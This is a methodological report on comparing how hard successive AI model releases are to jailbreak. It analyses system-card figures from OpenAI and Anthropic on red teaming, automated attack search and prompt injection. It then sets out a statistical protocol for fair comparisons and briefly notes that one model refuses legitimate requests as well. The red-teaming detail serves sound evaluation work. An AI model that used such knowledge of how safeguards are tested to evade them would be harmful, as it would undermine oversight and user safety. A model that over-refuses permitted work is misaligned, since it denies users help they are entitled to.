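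The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a similar system with four scores from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the system's baseline will also shift as models evolve, and that the Forum advises against relying on the draft while it collects comments.

Some scales leave effort out entirely. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a company that runs a jailbreak bounty programme, scores a jailbreak out of 10 by the shares of developers, models and subjects it works on and the quality of the output. In its worked example, a jailbreak that affects three of five developers, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% output quality, scores

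$$10\times(0.25\times0.6+0.15\times0.7+0.3\times0.667+0.3\times0.8)\approx6.95.$$

It would score 6.95 whether it took ten minutes or ten months to find.

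## What developers' release reports let a reader compare

Developers publish many of their jailbreak results in system cards, the reports on abilities and safety that they issue with new models. To judge whether a new release is harder to jailbreak than the last one, a reader has to find the test conditions in these cards. OpenAI's cards for two consecutive flagship models, GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), are detailed enough to show which test conditions a reader can find.

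OpenAI describes four jailbreak tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four similar tests of Astra. "Not stated" means the card's jailbreak sections don't include that information.

| Release and test | Attackers | Time and attempts | Access | Requests and criterion | Earlier release retested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, multi-turn | Strategies from OpenAI's own red teaming | Time not stated; several attempt budgets | Model without the full safeguards | Number and topics not stated; answer must meaningfully help cause harm | Yes |
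| GPT-5.6 Sol, automated search | OpenAI's programs | Over 700,000 GPU-hours; attempts not stated | Model with safeguards | Hacking tasks from CyberGym; model must complete the task | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, private testers | Four organisations | Over a month; hours and attempts not stated | Copy of the product, plus the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts | Cyber and biology, number not stated; prohibited answers to several requests | Not stated |
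| GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI | AISI's red team | Several rounds, often hours per jailbreak; attempts not stated | Monitor's reasoning, classifiers' verdicts and exact policy wording | Cyber, number not stated; universal jailbreak, required share not stated | Not stated |
| Astra, fixed prompts | Attack programs, one of them kept out of training | Time and attempts per prompt not stated | Model without safeguards | Biology, violence and cyber, number not stated; any unsafe help | Yes |
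| Astra, multi-turn | Adaptive attackers kept out of training | Time not stated; several attempt budgets | Model without safeguards | Number and topics not stated; answer could meaningfully help cause harm | Yes |
| Astra, automated search | OpenAI's programs | At least 200,000 GPU-hours; attempts not stated | Model with safeguards, plus the model's reasoning and internal policies | Cyber and biology; for cyber, a working exploit on ExploitBench | Not stated |
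| Astra, private testers | Four organisations | Not stated | Test interface showing which safeguard blocked a request | Number not stated; must break policy and preserve the model's ability | Not stated |

CyberGym and ExploitBench are collections of hacking tasks, and a GPU-hour here is an hour on an Nvidia A100 processor or the equivalent.

OpenAI reports retests of earlier models only for the three tests in which attackers faced the model without its production filters. For tests of the complete system, the cards give no matching jailbreak result for the previous release. A reader can therefore compare how well the models refuse, but not how hard it is to jailbreak the products that customers use.

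### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same prompts

For Astra's card, OpenAI sent one fixed set of jailbreak prompts to several models. It later added results for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models released on 22 September. The figures are the percentages of prompts on which each model gave no unsafe help:

| Category | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
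| Biology, high risk | 11.5 | 5.8 | 97.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
| Biology, severe | 12.1 | 10.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3 | 21.6 | 94.7 | 89.5 | 77.0 |
| Violence, severe | 38.0 | 48.3 | 98.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Cyber | 57.0 | 59.0 | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |

OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, but the widths of its 95% confidence intervals imply roughly 400 per category. With that many prompts, chance can't explain the gaps between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. A change in the prompts can't explain them either, because both models received the same ones.

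The bigger problem is that OpenAI instructed attack programs to write prompts that would jailbreak earlier GPT models. This favours the newer release, as OpenAI acknowledges in the card. If two equally robust models each failed on 3% of all possible attacks and had unrelated weaknesses, a set of attacks that always beat the older model would give refusal rates of 0% for the older model and 97% for the newer one, much like OpenAI's biology results.

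Two consecutive models from one developer probably share many weaknesses, so selection is unlikely to account for the whole gap. OpenAI also guarded against a different bias by taking half the prompts in each category from an attack program that it hadn't used to generate training data. Astra therefore can't have learned to refuse that program's attacks by training on them.

The card doesn't report refusal rates for the two halves separately, but the overall rates limit what they could be. Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts, so even if it refused every prompt from the familiar programs, it must have refused at least 94.6% of the unfamiliar half. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% overall, so it refused at most 11.6% of that half. The gap on unfamiliar biology attacks is therefore at least 83 percentage points. For cyber, the same reasoning puts Astra's refusal rate on the unfamiliar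 half at 83% or higher and GPT-5.6 Sol's anywhere from 18% to 100%, so the familiar attacks could in theory account for the entire gap.

The unfamiliar program was also instructed to beat past models, so this precaution doesn't remove the selection bias. The multi-turn test is less exposed to that bias because its attackers adapt to whichever model they face. In that test, Astra resisted attacks better than earlier models did. OpenAI had kept these attackers out of training and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained with. The score at each attack budget resembles 100% minus ASR@K, except that each attack is a conversation, so a budget of ten can involve many more than ten responses.

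Together, the two tests support the claim that Astra's refusals are harder to defeat than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but they don't establish by how much. On the fixed prompts, the attackers' success rate fell by a factor of about five for cyber and fifty for severe biology, and both factors depend on which models the attack programs had targeted.

Two days before the card came out, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported the cyber figures, 91.5% and 59%, without explaining how OpenAI had chosen the prompts. A reader could easily have taken 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol's usual refusal rate on harmful cyber requests. Cyber shows the smallest gain of the five categories, so OpenAI did not pick the most flattering one.

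A model's safety score can depend heavily on the prompts used. Astra's card reports another biology test, which used severe requests from synthetic data, red teaming and real traffic. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.3% for safety on those requests but 10.3% on the severe biology jailbreaks. Astra scored 99.8% on the requests and 98.2% on the jailbreaks.

Comparing Astra with GPT-6 Sol on the fixed prompts is fairer, because the attack programs had targeted neither model. On the severe biology prompts, GPT-6 Sol failed about ten times as often as Astra (18.7% against 1.8%). GPT-6 Luna scored higher than GPT-6 Sol on the cyber prompts, but OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

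The name GPT-5.6 Sol covers more than one version. In August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an updated GPT-5.6 Sol but kept the July version in Codex, its coding product. OpenAI cautions in Astra's card that figures for older models may come from later versions, and the card's table of jailbreak results lists the model only as GPT-5.6 Sol. The July and September cards may therefore describe different versions.

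The card includes one before-and-after comparison of the complete system, but OpenAI doesn't mention any jailbreaks in it. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also refused more harmless requests, 4.7% compared with 1%.

The card's clearest figures for a stated number of attempts are for prompt injection, in which a third party's text hijacks an agent, so they can't be used as jailbreak rates. In a test by the company Gray Swan, the estimated attack success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

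### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with every safeguard on

A reader can also compare GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol when both run without filters. The two performed similarly in OpenAI's multi-turn test in July, although the company called those results "directional rather than definitive". On the later fixed prompts, they again did about the same in three of five categories, but GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on high-risk biology and better on severe violence. These differences may depend on how many prompts the attack programs aimed at each model, which OpenAI doesn't state.

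Readers can't compare the complete systems from the July card, although several of its figures seem to allow it. OpenAI writes that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models, but readers can't tell from this how much still gets through. A tenfold increase from blocking 9% of harmful activity to blocking 90% cuts the share that gets through from 91% to 10%, while a tenfold increase from 0.9% to 9% cuts it only from 99.1% to 91%. A filter can also block more by catching more harmless activity, and OpenAI acknowledges that the new safeguards can get in the way of benign users.

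AISI's results don't show whether safeguards improved between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its experts took six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and they found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6 Sol, often within hours. But "within hours" could mean two hours or twelve, and OpenAI doesn't state how many experts took part or how many requests a jailbreak had to work on. OpenAI also improved the system between rounds, so each round tested a different version.

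If AISI's experts had less access when they tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol may be harder to jailbreak even though the times look similar. Even without that comparison, the rounds show that experts with inside knowledge of GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards kept finding jailbreaks that appeared to preserve the model's hacking ability. OpenAI worked to block the ones they reported, but AISI expected more red teaming to find similar jailbreaks.

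The automated search produced the most precise figures. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the CyberGym tasks with OpenAI's best universal jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the same jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks in the first round of red teaming, and on none after OpenAI added further protections.

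This comparison is well controlled because the attack and the tasks stayed the same while the safeguards changed. However, it compares two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards, and OpenAI designed the later version in response to the search that found this attack. The fall from 10% to zero shows that the fix works against one known jailbreak. OpenAI does not report running that jailbreak against GPT-5.5's safeguards.

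### Claude releases with different rules

Developers sometimes change what they want a model to refuse, so a release may freely give an answer that required a jailbreak on the previous one. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, which Fable 5's safeguards didn't allow. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the same exception.

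Suppose a tester has 100 cyber requests, 20 of which ask for vulnerabilities in source code. On Fable 5, attacks succeed on 10 of those 20 and on 8 of the other 80, for an attack success rate (ASR) of 18%. Fable 5.1 permits those 20 requests and answers them all without an attack, while attacks still succeed on 8 of the other 80. If the tester keeps the old list and judge, the ASR rises to 28%. If the tester drops the 20 permitted requests, it falls to 10%. Yet on the 80 requests that both releases should refuse, the ASR is 10% for both.

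Anthropic also adjusted the classifiers so that Fable 5.1 blocks fewer requests by mistake than Fable 5 did at launch. This reduction could come from more accurate classifiers or from a looser blocking threshold, which would also let more harmful requests through. To tell which, a reader would need both the jailbreak rate and the rate of mistaken blocks for each release.

In the summary of the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic writes that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. That term comes from Anthropic's draft severity scale, so testers may still have found less serious jailbreaks. The weight of the result also depends on how hard they searched, since more effort might have turned up a critical one. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Anthropic thinks there is no common standard for describing how severe a jailbreak is, so another developer could use "critical" to mean something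 else.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic ran its standard tests of harmful requests on Mythos 5.1, which gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. This result reflects how the model itself refuses, so it is not a jailbreak rate for Fable 5.1 as customers use it.

It may not be obvious which model answered a prompt sent to Fable 5. Anthropic says the system falls back to the less capable Opus 4.8 when Fable 5's classifiers detect cyber use. A harmful answer after that switch is a jailbreak of Opus 4.8, even if the results table lists it under Fable 5.

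### Why the tests change

A test stops being useful for comparing releases once models resist nearly every attack in it. Astra failed on 2.7% of the high-risk biology prompts, or about 11 in 400. If the next release fails on five or six in 400, chance could easily explain the difference. OpenAI would then need harder prompts to measure progress.

If OpenAI again writes prompts to beat its existing models, Astra will be in the position GPT-5.6 Sol is in now. Astra's score could fall from above 90% in one card to below 20% in the next without any change to the model. A reader who compared the two cards might conclude that Astra had become much weaker, or that the new release was a far larger advance than it was.

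OpenAI has already replaced other safety tests for this reason. It introduced its current set of difficult harmful requests because models were already scoring close to the maximum on the older set, and it has retired two prompt-injection tests that recent models had saturated. Because its policies, graders and data change, it advises readers not to compare scores on the harmful requests with scores in earlier cards unless the current table repeats those earlier scores.

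Developers also revise tests that aren't saturated. Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests for Claude Sonnet 5 to keep up with new threats and attackers' behaviour. OpenAI expected to revise the multi-turn jailbreak test it used on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the plots in the July and September cards may show results from different versions of the test.

Outside testing also differed between OpenAI's two models. Four private organisations tested each one, though OpenAI doesn't state whether they were the same four. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a jailbreak passed the first screening if it produced prohibited answers to several examples, and OpenAI then tried it on longer hacking tasks. For Astra, testers had to show first that a jailbreak gave access to prohibited areas, and then that it didn't reduce the model's ability.

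The testers reported findings on GPT-5.6 Sol, all of which OpenAI addressed before launch. They reported none on Astra that met the criteria. Astra may well be more robust, but a stricter criterion or less working time could also explain the difference. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them. The section on red teaming Astra describes no testing comparable to AISI's rounds on GPT-5.6 Sol, in which outsiders had found the most serious jailbreaks.

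Even the totals for computation aren't comparable. The 700,000 GPU-hours for GPT-5.6 Sol are OpenAI's total for its automated search, while the 200,000 for Astra cover only one part of the work and exclude the computation used by the attacking models. OpenAI also says its newer attack programs are more efficient, so each GPU-hour may produce more than it did in July.

### What developers withhold for security

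OpenAI's published account of Astra's safeguards summarizes an internal report that contains details that could help attackers. The company also keeps its detailed scenarios for biological attacks private because publishing them could be dangerous, but it has shown them to selected outsiders for feedback and validation.

These are good reasons, since people can copy a published jailbreak far faster than they could invent one. A list of harmful requests could reveal which steps in making a weapon experts consider hardest, and a record of which filter stopped which attack would show later attackers what to change. Publishing the prompts would also spoil them as a test.

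But what the table of OpenAI's tests mostly lacks is the number of requests, attempts, testers and working hours, and the share of requests on which a universal jailbreak must succeed. Publishing these would reveal little about how any attack works. A short working time might encourage attackers by showing them that an attack is feasible, but OpenAI published AISI's working time of six hours for GPT-5.5. It has also published when private testers first got access to GPT-5.6 Sol and how much computation OpenAI's own search used.

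When a number is missing, a reader can't tell whether the developer withheld it for security, left it out because it was unflattering, or didn't think anyone would need it. If a developer considers even these numbers too sensitive to publish, it could show them to trusted outsiders, as OpenAI did with its scenarios, and let them check whether two releases were given the same test.

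## How to run a fair comparison of two releases

Developers' reports rarely contain enough detail to compare two complete systems, so an evaluator usually has to retest both. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that there is no agreed method for doing this. The protocol below combines recommendations from several groups with methods from clinical trials, where researchers often compare treatments even though some patients never reach the outcome during the study.

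### The protocol in nine steps

1. State the claim to be tested. "Release B is safer" is too vague. A testable claim is that experts with ordinary API access and no inside knowledge need at least twice as long to find a universal jailbreak for cyber requests on Release B as on Release A. The evaluator should also write down which result would count against the claim.

2. Freeze both target systems. Ideally, the developer supplies a private copy of each, with the model, settings, filters and account rules fixed until the test ends. The developer can then patch a serious flaw in the public product immediately without changing the test. If only the live product is available, the evaluator can send it the same few dozen borderline requests every morning. A sudden change in how many it refuses suggests that the developer has updated something.

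3. Test both releases in the same period. Attackers learn from new publications, so a team working in autumn knows things that a team working in spring didn't. The evaluator therefore has to retest the older release even if figures for it already exist. Switching between releases every day or two gives a jailbreak published during the study about the same chance of helping against each.

4. Match access and budgets. Both releases need the same interface, documentation, exemptions and limit on answer length. Length matters because, as Chouldechova and colleagues note, one study found that measured success rates fell as models produced longer outputs, possibly because the judge's error rates changed. The budget should cap attempts, working hours and calls to any other model that helps write the attacks. In the experiments by He and colleagues, the automated attack that needed the fewest attempts,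 3.9 per request on average, made heavy use of a second model. A cap on attempts alone would have left that cost uncontrolled.

5. Run a fixed attack set and an equal-effort adaptive test. The fixed set should contain equal numbers of attacks first found on each release, or only attacks found on other models. Nguyen and colleagues recommend also sending the unmodified requests, with as many attempts as the attack gets. Suppose an attack with five attempts succeeds on 40% of requests, while the plain requests succeed on 10% with one attempt and 30% with five. The attack itself then adds 10 percentage points, and the extra attempts account for the other 20.

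6. Validate the judge on each release. It isn't enough that the judge's overall success rate matches the human labellers' rate. A judge that passes ten failures and misses ten successes will match it exactly while getting 20 verdicts wrong, and on the next release the errors may not cancel. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend checking whether the judge gives the same verdict when it sees a response twice or with different formatting. Language models sometimes favour their own outputs, so the judge shouldn't be a version of either release. If its error rates differ between releases, the evaluator can correct each success rate separately.

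7. Set the stopping rules in advance. They should cover when work on a request ends, when a team's time runs out and when the whole study ends. An evaluator who checks the results at five evenly spaced points, and stops as soon as the difference passes a 5% significance test, will find a false difference about 14% of the time.

8. Report success against budget, with intervals. One chart should show both releases' success rates at every budget up to the limit. The intervals need to reflect variation between requests and between repetitions of the whole test. A hundred responses from one automated search don't show how much a second search would differ. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a NIST report on benchmark statistics, use a regression model that also estimates how difficult each test item is and how much of the variation comes from each source.

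9. Keep logs for re-analysis. They should record every input, response, verdict and time in order, including failed calls and retries. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the logged data from earlier work weren't sufficient. Logs of successful attacks are dangerous, so the evaluator should store them securely and control who can read them.

### Several teams, each attacking both releases

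The adaptive test in step 5 is the hardest to make fair, because human teams differ in skill and improve with practice. If strong teams attack Release A and weak ones attack Release B, Release B will look more robust than it is. A crossover design, borrowed from medicine, reduces this problem by having every team attack both releases. The evaluator randomly picks half the teams to start with Release A, and the rest start with Release B.

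Random order also balances the effect of practice. Teams may work faster on their second release, but each release comes second for half the teams. Teams shouldn't share findings until the study ends. The evaluator should hide the releases' names where possible, although experienced testers may recognise a model from its style.

A team that tests two releases carries both practice and specific attacks from the first to the second. Randomizing the order doesn't correct for attacks that carry over in only one direction. Suppose two releases are equally robust, a fresh team needs ten hours to jailbreak either one, and half the teams start with each. Attacks found on Release B also work on Release A, so teams that start with B need only one hour on A. Attacks found on A fail on B, but practice cuts the time on B to five hours. The average is 5.5 hours for Release A and 7.5 for Release B, so Release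 B appears about 36% harder to jailbreak. In the agent-hijacking competition, attacks also carried over between Claude Opus 4.5 and weaker models more in one direction than the other.

The evaluator therefore needs a rule for attacks carried from one release to the other. One workable rule has three parts:

- Each team tries all the attacks it kept from the first release during the first half hour on the second.
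- If one works, it counts as a success, because a real attacker would reuse it too, but the log marks it as carried over.
- The evaluator reports the comparison for all runs and again for each team's first release only.

In the example, the comparison of first releases gives ten hours for both, which exposes the problem. It is less precise, though, because it uses half the runs and compares different teams.

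### Times when some teams never succeed

Suppose eight teams each have up to 16 hours per release to find a universal jailbreak. A plus sign marks a censored result:

| Team | Attacked first | Hours on Release A | Hours on Release B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 6 | 13 |
| 2 | A | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | A | 9 | 16+ |
| 4 | A | 16+ | 16+ |
| 5 | B | 1 | 7 |
| 6 | B | 3 | 16+ |
| 7 | B | 5 | 10+ |
| 8 | B | 14 | 16+ |

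Team 7's run on Release B ended at ten hours because of a network failure.

The successful runs averaged 5.7 hours on Release A and 8.0 hours on Release B, a ratio of 1.4, but these averages leave out the five of eight runs on Release B that did not succeed.

A survival curve uses all the runs. It shows the share of runs that haven't yet produced a jailbreak at each point in time. The standard way to estimate it, the Kaplan–Meier method, starts at 100% and changes only when a team succeeds. At each success, the evaluator multiplies the current share by the fraction of ongoing runs that remain unbroken. For Release B:

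| Hours | Runs in progress | Successes | Share still unbroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 100% × 7/8 = 87.5% |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 87.5% × 6/7 = 75% |
| 13 | 5 | 1 | 75% × 4/5 = 60% |

Team 7's run was interrupted after ten hours, so it counts as in progress at four and seven hours but not at 13. The comparison uses the ten hours of observed resistance, without any guess about what would have happened next.

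An estimated 60% of runs against Release B would therefore still be unbroken after 16 hours. With only eight runs, the 95% interval is wide, from about 20% to 85%. For Release A, the curve falls to 50% at five hours and 12.5% at 14 hours. The median time to jailbreak is five hours for Release A and more than 16 hours for Release B.

The method assumes that runs end early for reasons unrelated to their chances of success. A network failure probably meets this assumption. If a team quits because it has run out of ideas, removing its run leaves the runs that were more likely to succeed, and the curve will make the release look weaker than it is. The evaluator should ask teams to keep working until the limit and record why any of them stopped early.

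Under the constant-chance model, Release A takes an average of 8 hours per success (56 hours for seven successes) and Release B about 33 (98 hours for three). The ratio is 4.1, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.1 to 16 if the runs are treated as independent. With only each team's first release included, the ratio is 4.5, so carried-over attacks don't seem to explain the gap, though this check has only four successes.

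The crossover design also allows a comparison within each team. Release B lasted longer than Release A for seven of the eight teams, and Team 4 broke neither. If the releases were equally robust, the same release would last longer for all seven teams only about 1.6% of the time.

The ratio can mislead if the chance of success changes over time. For example, teams that know a public attack might break Release A within minutes, while the other teams find A as hard to break as B. The evaluator can then compare the average time each release stays unbroken within the 16-hour limit, which is the area under its survival curve. This average can be calculated without assuming how the chance of success varies, and it is 7.0 hours for Release A and 12.9 hours for Release B.

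### How many successful jailbreaks a comparison needs

The precision of a comparison of jailbreak times depends mainly on the number of successful jailbreaks. The number of teams matters less, because a run that ends without success adds little information about the ratio of the two releases' times.

The usual calculation uses the hazard, which is the chance of success in the next short period for a run that hasn't yet succeeded. If Release A's hazard is always *r* times Release B's, the hazard ratio is *r*. Each hazard may rise or fall over time as long as the ratio stays constant. With equal numbers of runs on each release, the total number of successes needed, *D*, is

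$$D=\frac{4\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{(\ln r)^2}\approx\frac{31.4}{(\ln r)^2}.$$

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

| True hazard ratio | Successes needed, both releases together |
|---|---|
| 2 | 66 |
| 4 | 17 |
| 10 | 6 |

The formula is an approximation for large samples, so the figures for fourfold and especially tenfold differences are only a rough guide. It also assumes that different teams attack each release. In a crossover, the number needed depends on how much the teams differ in skill, and an evaluator can estimate that number by simulating the planned study.

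Suppose, for example, that 70% of runs on Release A succeed within 16 hours and the hazard is constant. If the true ratio is two, about 45% of runs on Release B will succeed, and the 66 successes needed across both releases will take around 115 runs and 1,200 hours of team time. If the true ratio is ten, only about 11% of runs on Release B will succeed, but the six successes needed will take around 15 runs and 180 hours. Few evaluators would have the resources for the larger study, so even a well-designed test with human teams may miss a modest improvement from one release to the next.

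If nobody jailbreaks either release, the evaluator needs to give attackers more time or more access, or set an easier criterion, such as success on half the requests. Any change must apply equally to both releases.

Automated tests make large samples easier to run. To distinguish a success rate of 10% from one of 5% with the same power, an evaluator needs about 430 requests per release if each release is tested on different requests. Sending the same requests to both releases usually reduces that number.

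### Do large gaps need a standard test?

A sceptic could argue that evaluators don't need to spend months standardising the conditions when one release can be jailbroken in minutes and another takes hours. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports a more than hundredfold spread in the cost of jailbreaking four models, and by the formula above, about six successes are enough to detect a tenfold difference.

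Extra runs reduce the effect of chance, but they can't remove the bias that arises if the testers of one release had inside knowledge or an easier success criterion. The large gap FAR.AI found between models is informative in large part because FAR.AI sent the same attacks and requests to every model.

Still, an evaluator can sometimes leave a bias in place after showing that it is too small to explain the gap. Suppose teams take an average of 20 minutes to jailbreak Release A and ten hours to jailbreak Release B, with ten successes on each. The ratio is 30, and if the chance of success per hour is constant, its 95% interval runs from about 12 to 74, so chance can't explain the difference.

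But the tests differed in two ways. The teams attacking Release A had design documents, which may have made them up to five times faster. They also needed answers to only half the requests, while the teams attacking Release B needed answers to all of them, which may have made the task on Release B take up to three times as long. If these effects multiply, they inflated the ratio by a factor of at most 15.

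In general, suppose mismatch *i* made the measured ratio between *lᵢ* and *uᵢ* times too large, and let *R*_low and *R*_high be the ends of the interval for chance. Then

$$\frac{R_{\text{low}}}{u_1u_2\cdots}\;\le\;\text{true ratio}\;\le\;\frac{R_{\text{high}}}{l_1l_2\cdots}.$$

Here the limits are 12/15 = 0.8 and 74/1 = 74, so Release B could be anything from slightly weaker than Release A to far stronger, even though the thirtyfold gap is statistically significant. Adding teams would narrow the interval for chance around 30, but could not raise the lower limit above 30/15 = 2. Running a few teams on Release A without the documents might help more by narrowing the range for that mismatch.

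Logs can narrow the range for the criterion without more attacks. If they show when each team on Release B first got answers to half the requests, the evaluator can recalculate those times under Release A's easier criterion and remove the mismatch. If the evaluator can't measure a range, they can calculate how large the bias would have to be to erase the gap. If the ratio of 30 is accurate and the criterion accounts for a factor of three, the design documents would have to make teams ten times faster to account for the rest. Readers can then decide whether that is plausible. This calculation treats the two effects as independent, but design documents might help more when the task is harder.

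Success rates allow a similar calculation. Suppose two judges applied different criteria to 200 requests per release, and people then reread the stored responses. They find that 60 of Release A's responses are successes under any reasonable criterion and another 20 are debatable. For Release B, 24 are clear successes and 30 are debatable. Release A's success rate is therefore between 30% and 40%, and Release B's between 12% and 27%. These ranges don't overlap, so Release B has the lower rate on these responses however anyone classifies the debatable ones.

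### What existing guidance covers

Published guidance is strongest on definitions and judges. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining what the test measures, choosing quantities that are worth comparing, checking that answering the requests would be harmful, and reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method. Following all four recommendations would avoid most of the faults they found in published comparisons. But they don't specify how to match two human red teams or what to do when the attackers run out of time.

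Nguyen and colleagues give more practical detail. Their minimum record for reproducing a test includes the model's numerical precision, the number of separate searches, the stopping rule and the calls made to other models. They describe it as a protocol for reporting and validation and don't claim that it measures real-world harm. Most of it concerns automated attacks, so it leaves open how to handle the order in which people attack the releases and what they learn along the way.

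The AI Security Institute designed its principles to help a developer decide whether one system's safeguards meet a requirement, not to compare two releases. Under these principles, the developer states what its safeguards must achieve, lists them, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and then decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The evidence can include red teaming, tests on existing datasets and automated attacks, and the institute wants third parties to gather or assess some of it. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* shows how such evidence can support a decision about one system, using an example safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. Two releases could both meet the same requirement and still differ tenfold in the effort needed to break them.

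MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, comes closer to a standard comparison. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, which used the same judge for every system and every kind of harm. The judge's instructions were therefore the same throughout, but it may still have made errors more often for some systems or kinds of harm than for others. The test requests came from a practice set that developers can use while building their models, so a release might do well partly because its developer had prepared for those requests.

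The benchmark's main result, the resilience gap between a system's safe-response rates with and without attacks, can also mislead readers who don't see both rates. Suppose Release A gives safe responses to 99% of plain requests and 89% of attacks, while Release B gives safe responses to 70% of plain requests and 65% of attacks. Release B has the smaller gap, five points rather than ten, but it gives unsafe responses to more than three times as many attacks as Release A.

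The consortium's later paper, *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026), covers how to choose the attacks. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues argue that widely publicised jailbreak styles dominate many test sets, while less visible kinds of attack may be missing. They assign each attack to exactly one category, based on how the prompt manipulates the model, and report results by category. An evaluator can use these categories to build the fixed set in step 5 and show which kinds of attack it covers. The methodology excludes multi-turn attacks, so it can't replace the equal-effort test.

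Government guidance has mostly addressed ordinary benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft until 31 March 2026, and NIST (2026) sought comments in August on another draft, AI 200-2, from people who run evaluations or use the reports. These drafts aren't settled standards. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly leaves out safeguard testing and red teaming, even when the tests are automated. It also leaves out the interpretation of results.

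Two other documents give guidance on individual test conditions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends testing complete systems as well as their underlying models, so an evaluator who follows it would freeze two configurations of each release in step 2. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes standards for evaluators' access. Access can be adequate for each release and still unequal between them, so a comparison also needs a rule that access be equal.

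GovAI recommends that companies report how easily attackers can bypass their safeguards and how well the model performs once they do, with separate results for each major deployment configuration. It also asks for the rate at which safeguards block harmless requests. Its proposals concern biological misuse, and it offers them as a basis for a future standard. They would give readers much better information for comparing releases, but evaluators would still have to decide how to match the attackers' time and skill.

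### A minimum reporting list

Many evaluators can't afford several teams, two frozen systems and hundreds of hours of work. The cheapest improvement is probably to give the same testers a day or two with the previous release, under the same conditions. Even without that retest, a report can include the facts that a later evaluator would need to match the conditions or bound the bias:

- The exact target system: the version of the model, its settings and standing instructions, the safeguards that were on, and the dates of the test.
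- The attackers' interface, inside knowledge and exemptions from account rules.
- The number of attackers, their experience, and whether they had tested an earlier release.
- The limits on attempts, hours and calls to other models, and how much of each the attackers used, including in runs that failed.
- The number of harmful requests in each category, where they came from, and the success rate without any attack.
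- The source of the attacks, which model each was first developed on, and whether the attackers could adapt them.
- The criterion for a successful answer and, for a universal jailbreak, the share of requests on which it had to work.
- The judge's version and instructions, and its error rates on this release.
- The stopping rule, and the reason any run ended early.
- Results at several budgets, with intervals and the number of successes behind each figure.
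- Any earlier release tested alongside this one, and every condition that differed between the two tests.

Most items need only a sentence or a number. If the evaluator can't publish an item for security reasons, they should state in the report that it exists and who has checked it.
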